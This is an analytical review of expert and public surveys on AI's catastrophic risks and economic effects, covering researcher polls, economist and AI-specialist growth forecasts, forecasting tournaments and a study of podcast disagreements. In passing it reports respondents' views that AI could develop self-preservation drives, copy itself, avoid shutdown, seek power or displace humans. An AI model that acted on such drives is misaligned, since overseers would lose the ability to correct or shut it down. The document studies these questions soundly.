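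Answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people could control, tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. Others thought that advanced AI would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and considered catastrophe a serious concern. The first group knew less about the theory of AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (In the abstract, Field says that only 21% had heard of it, which does not fit the detailed results.)

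People who already fear AI may be more likely to read about its dangers, so the association does not establish that learning the theory makes people worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field also took part, so they had chosen the subject before they answered. Respondents may also have considered an idea without knowing its name. The gaps in vocabulary extended to machine learning, where 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in the theory of how machines learn.

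The largest differences between groups came from very few safety researchers. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Every average Field gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the averages come from only seven people. If so, professional group accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance in answers to the statement. Without those seven people, it accounts for about 1%, so academics and industry staff had nearly the same spread of views.

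About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views if they take the risks seriously but think the loudest warnings go too far. A journalist who reported only one of the answers could make the same person look either worried or dismissive.

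### Experts, practitioners and the public

Smaller and differently recruited samples can give a much gloomier picture of the profession. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, November 2026) analyses 2025 survey responses from 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. Among the practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative and 51% expected its future effect to be negative. Among the public, the figures were 83% and 77%.

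With 76 practitioners, chance alone could move these percentages by about 11 points either way, which is far too little to explain the difference from the London survey, where 9% thought that risks outweighed benefits. Recruitment could explain more of the difference. Loakman and Lin used university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and encouraged people to pass the survey on, so they may have reached groups who shared a low opinion of AI. Their public sample was also much more negative than the UK public in the official 2023 survey. Because both groups were more negative than their counterparts elsewhere, recruitment or wording is a more likely cause than a sharp fall in confidence among practitioners, though opinion may have worsened somewhat between 2024 and 2025.

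The gap between practitioners and the public within the same survey is more informative because both groups answered the same questions. About 30% of the public respondents worked in technology but not in AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the public. A technical job alone may therefore not make people hopeful about AI, though the comparison is too small to be conclusive. Working on AI may make people hopeful, or hopeful people may be more likely to choose that work.

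A larger American study also found that experts were more positive about AI than the public. In 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts, defined as people based in the US who had published on AI, and more than 5,000 other adults. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. The survey also found that 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years.

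The answers to the personal question partly reflect the experts' own circumstances. Someone whose career depends on AI can reasonably expect to gain from it while expecting other people to lose, so the 76% is weaker evidence of the experts' view of society than their answers about jobs. Among the experts, men were more optimistic than women, and those at universities had less trust in companies to develop AI responsibly than those employed by companies did.

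In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could favour this without expecting a catastrophe. One who put the chance at 5% might think that high enough to justify a delay, and another might want a delay mainly because of worries about jobs or misinformation.

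### Philosophers and theorists beside technical researchers

None of the recent surveys compares philosophers with computer scientists on the risk of extinction. An older survey, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, posted online in 2025), came closer. The two philosophers carried it out in 2012 and 2013, recorded respondents' home disciplines, and questioned four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and highly cited AI researchers.

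Respondents overall gave about a one-in-three chance that machines far more intelligent than people would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The philosophy and theory group gave a higher probability of existential catastrophe than the Greek association or the highly cited researchers did. This is what one would expect if philosophical training made people more alert to extreme risks.

The AGI group's answers weaken that explanation. Its members gave catastrophe the highest probability of any group, although many of them were technical researchers. They also gave an extremely good outcome more probability than the philosophers and theorists did. They stood out for being interested enough in AGI to attend a conference about it. In the London survey, too, the researchers who expected AGI were both more afraid of catastrophe and more enthusiastic about speed. The philosophers at the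 other conference had also chosen to attend a meeting about AI, which most philosophers never do. With only a few dozen people in each group, the survey is better evidence about who attended AI conferences in the early 2010s than about how studying philosophy affects a person's views.

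## Economists and AI specialists forecast the same economy

Few economists took part in the surveys of AI researchers, and people often assume that economists would have been less excited and less alarmed than the researchers. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the New York Times correspondent Ben Casselman, who contrasted Silicon Valley's belief that AI will rapidly reshape the labour market with economists' "skepticism bordering on dismissiveness".

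*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical forecasts of the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The economists and AI specialists received $100 an hour.

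### The groups and the scenarios

The economists had to hold a doctorate in economics or a related field and work as economists, so this group roughly represents a single discipline. The AI specialists, whom Karger and colleagues call "AI experts", qualified through their jobs; 27 worked for companies that build or apply the most capable models, and 25 studied AI policy at American think tanks. Differences between the two groups may therefore come from employers as well as training. Age could matter too, since nearly 90% of the AI specialists were under 45, compared with 62% of the economists.

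Only about 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists invited completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, describes the participants as leading economists in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. But only two of these economists came from the pool of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, and most had never published in one of the discipline's top five journals. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent but did not adjust the AI specialists' results.

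Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI assists people. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI works as a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
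- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and reduces years of research to months or days.

A capability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios covered what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it, so a respondent could expect both very capable systems and slow adoption.

The economists and the AI specialists barely differed about how fast AI would advance. The economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14.0% and the AI specialists 16.1%. For slow progress, the figures were 38.6% and 38.1%. The two groups also made similar forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product when no scenario was specified. Both groups' median forecast was 2.5% for the five years to 2030. For the five years to 2050, the economists' median was 2.5% and the AI specialists' was 3.0%.

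### More growth, with less of it for workers

The groups disagreed more when Karger and colleagues asked them to assume rapid progress. These are their median forecasts for 2050 under that assumption:

| Outcome | Recent level | Economists | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 45% | 40% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 6% | 8% |
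| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 55% | 54% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 80% | 80% |

The AI specialists expected faster growth, but also higher unemployment and a smaller share of output for workers. A single question about whether AI would be good for the economy could not have captured this combination.

The AI specialists expected about as many people to leave the labour force as the economists did, and the same concentration of wealth. The difference between their growth forecasts is uncertain, because only 47 AI specialists gave usable answers. The 95% confidence interval for the median forecast runs from 3.5% to 7.0% for the AI specialists and from 3.0% to 4.0% for the economists.

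The income forecasts are hard to reconcile with the rest. If growth rose steadily from the 3.7% that the AI specialists forecast for the late 2020s to 5.3%, the economy would roughly triple in size by 2050. Workers together would earn more than twice as much as they do now, even if they received only 40% of output. Yet the AI specialists expected median household income to rise by just 18%. They may have expected a small number of people to take most of the pay, but each median comes from a separate question, so the medians may be inconsistent with one another. The economists' forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree.

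### Computer scientists answer the same questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the same institute, asked a shorter version of the questions from 9 February to 2 March 2026. It had a separate group of computer scientists, which allows a closer comparison of disciplines. Karger and colleagues report these medians:

| Outcome | Economists | Computer scientists | AI specialists |
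|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress by 2030 | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| GDP growth in 2050, no scenario assumed | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth in 2050 after rapid progress | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050 after rapid progress | 55% | 50% | 52% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth in 2050 after rapid progress | 80.0% | 84.7% | 80.2% |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did, but expected it to have larger effects. They forecast more growth, fewer people in work or looking for it, and more concentrated wealth. But the groups had only 51 and 54 members, and the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts (3.1% to 5.6%) overlapped with the computer scientists' (3.8% to 10.0%).

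Economists' median probability of rapid progress was twice as high on this panel as in the main survey. The two samples contained different economists, which may explain the gap, but some opinions may also have shifted over the winter. Both surveys had closed by early March 2026, so they do not reflect any later gains in AI capabilities, and respondents might now give the three scenarios different probabilities.

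### Why economists expect bottlenecks

When the economists explained in writing why they expected capable AI to produce only modest growth, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

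Some of these obstacles would only delay growth, but a bottleneck, an essential task that AI does not speed up, could limit it for much longer. In a talk for the Hoover Institution, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones asked whether bottlenecks sharply limit the prospects for faster growth over the next two decades.

The answer depends largely on how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose an economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks, such as office work and nursing, and each produces one unit. AI then makes office work ten times as productive and leaves nursing unchanged. A standard formula for total output is

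output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here A and B are the amounts of office work and nursing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

- If the two are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1, and output is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 times its original level.
- If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times its original level.

With the lower elasticity, even unlimited office work could at most double output, because patients would still need just as many nurses. Output could rise further, to about 2.3 times its original level, if three-quarters of all workers became nurses. The economists expected a shift of this kind, forecasting that care and service workers would grow from about 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050 under rapid progress. The AI specialists forecast only 50%.

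The example also helps explain why the AI specialists could expect both more growth and more harm to workers. Easier substitution raises growth but reduces workers' share of income. Suppose that machines do all the office work, people do all the nursing, and each group earns what its last unit of work adds to output. If the two kinds of work were perfect substitutes, nurses would receive only 9% of income, and their total pay would not rise despite the 5.5-fold increase in output. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would receive 91% of a smaller total income, and their pay would more than triple.

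The economists forecast that labour's share would fall to 45%, so they did not expect workers to do as well as the nurses in this example. The example assumes that humans do all the nursing, but in practice AI may take over more tasks every year.

### When machines can do every task

Bottlenecks can hold growth back only while AI cannot do some necessary tasks. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a model by Korinek and Suh in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in the low-elasticity example. If machines can do every task within 20 years, growth still reaches about 18% a year, but wages fall by about 85%. People still have jobs, but they compete with abundant machines.

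Those who expect explosive growth, far above anything in recent history, add a feedback loop to this argument. A firm can buy more machines today, but there are only so many people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less. If AI could replace workers, the economy could use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output. As Karger and colleagues recount, Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which AI also automates research. More AI researchers would then find more ideas, which would make all AI workers more productive and keep the growth rate rising. In another review, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly half if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. They acknowledged that regulation, physical limits or a failure to align AI with human goals could prevent such growth.

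Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, argued at Stanford in October 2025 that productive capacity could double every year. According to *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, a report of the talk in the student-run Alma Mater, he estimated that a $50,000 computer chip performs about as many calculations per second as a human brain. If software used that computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the chip might earn back its cost in a year, and he inferred the annual doubling from that.

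That conclusion requires the owners to reinvest everything the chips earn. If they reinvested a fifth, capacity would grow by about 20% a year, before subtracting chips that wear out. That would still be extraordinary growth, but the software does not yet exist. The calculation also assumes that buyers keep wanting more of what the chips produce.

The talk also covered a disagreement about which period of history to forecast from. Besiroglu cited a survey in which prominent growth economists expected the economy to grow about 2% a year over the coming century, with most ranges running from 1% to 4%. They relied mainly on the steady growth since the Second World War. He looked back over thousands of years, during which growth accelerated as larger populations produced more ideas, until falling birth rates broke the link. This longer history makes another acceleration easier to imagine, but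 it applies only if AI workers can make up for the lost population growth.

Another result from the main survey fits the explosive-growth argument. For 2050 under rapid progress, the economists and the AI specialists both gave a median forecast of 2.5% for growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that comes from using labour and capital more efficiently. The AI specialists' higher GDP forecast would then have to come from more labour or more machinery, and they didn't expect more people in work. They may have been thinking of large numbers of AI workers, or they may have found an unfamiliar economic measure hard to forecast.

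Even people who build explosive-growth models do not always accept the results as forecasts. A model from the research organisation Epoch AI has a default growth rate of about 30% a year by 2035. Cunningham quotes its lead author, Erdil, as saying that he did not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

### Acemoglu's 0.71%

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced one of the lowest estimates in 2024. Cunningham sets out the inputs:

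- AI could affect 20% of US tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. That amounts to 20% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks.
- Automation would cut labour costs by an average of 27% in those tasks, and 4.6% × 27% is about 1.2%.
- Labour is only part of what the tasks cost. Acemoglu's final figure of 0.71% implies that it makes up a little over half.

The result is an increase in total factor productivity of at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53% because the early evidence came from tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

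The method is a simple formula, so the choice of inputs determines the estimate. Aghion and Bunel applied the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and reached a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu took the share of affected tasks from a 2023 study of language models, so his estimate does not account for AI that can do most human work.

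AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's 0.71% with Korinek's 18%. Acemoglu estimated the total gain over ten years from automating a small share of tasks, while Korinek and Suh calculated annual growth in a scenario where machines learn to do everything. The figures are not directly comparable, but Acemoglu and Korinek are both prominent economists who published their estimates through the National Bureau of Economic Research. The range of views within economics is far wider than the difference between the median economist and the median AI specialist.

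### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Cunningham, who works on the economics of AI, compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters would predict similar growth if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Much of the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts comes from how many tasks they assumed AI could perform, which supports his conclusion. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, attributes the range of growth estimates to a combination of assumptions, including which tasks AI can cover, how quickly it is adopted, and how well different kinds of work complement each other.

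Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on their economists and reached the opposite conclusion. Each economist had given a low, middle and high estimate of growth, both with no scenario assumed and with rapid progress assumed. Karger and colleagues turned these into a probability curve for each economist, pooled the curves, and divided the variance of the pooled forecast for 2030 into four parts:

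| Source of variance in forecasts of GDP growth | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Disagreement between economists about AI's effects accounted for 16.1% of it, and disagreement about AI's capabilities for 0.3%. These shares correspond to standard deviations of about 0.6 and less than 0.1 percentage points of growth. The shares were similar among the AI specialists, at 14.3% for effects and 0.5% for capabilities.

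Part of the 16.1% may be disagreement about capabilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists could both assume rapid progress and imagine different machines, though the written explanations suggested that most understood the scenarios in similar ways. The calculation also merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario. If one economist expected slow progress and another moderate, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts would count as disagreement about effects. But the median growth forecasts for these two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, so correcting for this would probably add about one percentage point to the 0.3%.

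A more important limit is that the economists, on average, expected even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so disagreeing about its probability made little difference to their forecasts. The contribution of disagreement about capabilities rises with the square of that added growth. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add about seven points, and nothing else had changed, disagreement about capabilities would have mattered as much as disagreement about effects.

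Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and thinks it would raise growth by 6 points, while the other gives it a 10% chance and thinks it would raise growth by 3.6 points. Here, disagreement about capabilities accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3.1%. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy, even though Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed.

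The later panel offers some support for Karger and colleagues. Its economists thought rapid AI progress twice as likely as economists in the main survey did, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was the same, at 2.5%.

The economists may not have fully imagined the rapid scenario. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that it might happen and that the consequences would be enormous. Other economists may have assumed rapid progress in the survey but still forecast a familiar economy. The survey page also displayed past data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to historical levels. But AI still can't do everything in the rapid scenario, so bottlenecks are a legitimate reason to expect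 moderate growth.

Karger and colleagues also found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. Economists and AI specialists differed by about 2 percentage points in the average probability they gave to rapid progress, while the middle half of the economists' answers ranged from 6.7% to 20%. Group membership would therefore explain only about 1% of the variance in answers. Field also explained very little in Bao's survey.

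The two groups differed more in their forecasts of growth after rapid progress, although they still overlapped. The AI specialists had the higher median, but at least a quarter of them forecast growth of 3.1% or less in 2050, which was below the economists' median. Another quarter forecast 10% or more, which is close to explosive growth.

### Support for policies

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the US government should adopt each of six policies. These are the shares who said yes to five of them, with at most minor changes:

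| Policy | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job paying at least $15 an hour | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

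The sixth was a "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on speeding up AI. The text of the working paper puts economists' support for it at 55.8%, but the accompanying chart appears to give that figure for AI specialists and 34.6% for economists.

All four groups favoured retraining and better unemployment insurance. The largest disagreement was over guaranteed jobs, which the public was about four times as likely to support as the economists. Different expectations about AI cannot explain much of this gap, because the public's median forecasts for growth and the labour force were close to the economists'. The AI specialists' forecasts do not explain their preferences well either. They expected higher unemployment after rapid progress than the economists did, but were slightly less likely to support a basic income. However, the survey questions about support did not specify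 a scenario, and some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable.

The economists considered more than growth and employment when choosing which policies to support. They thought guaranteed jobs would bring more people into the labour force than any other policy, but only 13.7% supported the idea. A majority supported better unemployment insurance, even though the median economist expected it to have no effect on growth or the size of the labour force. Some valued it as a way to keep society stable.

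Economics training may have influenced these choices more than it influenced the forecasts. Economists who opposed a basic income often argued that it would discourage work and that the 15% sales tax needed to pay for it would hurt the economy. Incentives and the costs of taxation are central topics in an economics degree, although people who already dislike large government programmes may also be more likely to study economics. The economists and the public expected similar growth but wanted different policies, so better forecasts of AI would not settle this disagreement.

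## AI specialists and superforecasters on the risk of extinction

AI specialists and superforecasters have disagreed far more about whether AI will cause human extinction than AI specialists and economists did about the economy, and months of paid debate barely changed either group's views. Superforecasters do not share a discipline, and they built their forecasting records mostly on questions that resolved within two years. The comparison is therefore between generalists and people who study AI, whatever either group studied at university.

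### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, about half were superforecasters and half were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as typically working on these subjects in academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks, so they came from several disciplines and sectors.

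Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online with others of their own type, and later debated with the other group. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction, so they offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, for predicting other participants' forecasts, and for writing persuasive explanations. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, which is a much stricter test than the collapse of civilisation.

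The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it, with one exception. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the specialists' figure for AI. For AI and nuclear war, "specialists" means experts on the danger being forecast.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
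|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The institute stressed that specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratios between the two groups' extinction estimates are almost the same for both risks. Whatever made specialists more worried was apparently not peculiar to AI. Either specialist knowledge or a selection effect could explain the difference. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that the estimates reflect a general tendency to expect disaster as well as knowledge of any one subject.

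Recruitment seriously complicates the comparison between the two groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If all of those experts gave estimates above the expert median, only about one in seven of the other experts did. The real split was surely less extreme, but the calculation shows how far a social movement could have raised the experts' median. Experts were also much more likely than superforecasters to drop out (51% against 19%), so those who finished were an unusual group.

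The exact figures are also fragile. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of the risk of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but they were the employee's personal opinion, not a finding.

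Different expectations about the arrival of AGI explain some of the gap. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, which would raise it from 0.38% to above 1.5%. The specialists gave 3% without assuming anything about AGI's arrival.

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where no outcome would ever show them to be wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the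 short run, and overestimated how much risk other people saw.

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, which gave an advantage to participants whose own views were near the middle of the group. Some participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations for the lack of movement in the forecasts: feedback arrived slowly, the written notes took effort to read, and many experts left.

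### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
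| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. But the experts did worse on climate technology, which weakens the case for giving their fears about AI more weight. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. In all six cases the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change as well as knowledge of the field.

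The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Neither did better than a simple forecast that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. People who tended to predict little change therefore did well on most of the questions but badly on those about AI.

The institute found no reliable correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%. Even if one group's forecasts proved clearly more accurate, that would not settle the disagreement about extinction, since someone can correctly predict how capable AI becomes and still misjudge whether it kills people.

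### Eight weeks of discussion between opponents

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes 22 participants, 11 sceptical about catastrophe from AI and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which funded the project) and others in the effective altruism community. The project is useful as a close study of what the disagreement consists of, but because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap can't be used to estimate how far the two professions differ on average.

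Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to one another and talking on video calls. Sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and concerned participants a median of 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their own change to the arguments. The remaining disagreement did not seem to come from misunderstanding, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

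The main task was to find "cruxes", the questions whose answers would change people's estimates the most and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but agreed that a demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one.

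Even so, the institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. The institute notes that two sides this far apart are unlikely to have one question that would bring them together, because if it existed they would already disagree less. The two groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about whether researchers could make AI systems follow human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects, which dominate public discussion of AI, mattered little to either side.

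The two groups agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. They differed largely on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

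The two groups based those dates on different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, after humans arrived. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and had more confidence in society's response.

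The institute adds that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of its summary objected that their position may require such arguments, since anyone who expects the future to break with the past has to explain why, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude that a general preference for long arguments makes people worry, at least until someone has tested the same people on other subjects.

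### What podcast guests disagree about

The collaboration needed months of work from 22 willing people. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in conversations that already existed. Their material was episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, recorded between 2018 and March 2026. (Two episodes were unavailable.)

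Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models sorted premises into facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and evaluations of what is good or bad. They also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed.

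This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared almost every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as views that one person could not hold together. They then searched for the premises that clashed, and labeled a clash a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

An imagined exchange between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrates the method. LeCun argued that the dangers are manageable, and Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements and three underlying questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast), whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones (a causal question), and whether the long history of countermeasures to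 new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance (a factual question). LeCun and Yampolskiy are both computer scientists, so a difference of discipline does not explain their disagreement.

Averaged over all the pairs with a clash, the results were:

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
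| Fact about the present or past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the roots were causal claims or forecasts, a much larger share than in what guests talked about overall. The most common pessimistic story was that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it and it does not evolve.

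Values rarely divided the two sides because almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad. But two people who agree on that and have the same estimate of the risk could still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit. The 11% therefore applies to arguments about whether AI is dangerous, and could be much too low for arguments about what to do.

### How far to trust the 11%

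Fridman chose the guests, and people with a strong public case are more likely to be invited than people who are unsure. Each conclusion also appears in about a hundred pairs, so a few talkative guests could dominate thousands of comparisons. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and values still came out 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points below their share of premises.

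Humans checked only the extraction of arguments, not the later step in which models decided which clashes were roots. In an earlier version, two doctoral students raised partial objections to 11 of 109 extracted arguments. After the team changed its instructions to the models, the students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. The second check used the same 30 summaries as the first, so its result may slightly overstate how well the method works.

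One objection is that people leave their values unspoken, and researchers cannot question a transcript. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluations it found were unstated. They also cite the institute's adversarial collaboration, where opponents had months to make unstated values explicit and still disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

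The first reply is stronger, though a model can fill in only the values that an argument needs, and a guest may have other motives for making it. The collaboration provides less independent support than it seems to, because its organisers asked for probabilities and for evidence that would change them, which left little room for moral disagreement to appear. A better defence is that the podcast study used the same method on AI and human relationships and traced about 30% of root disagreements to values, so the method can find such conflicts when guests express them.

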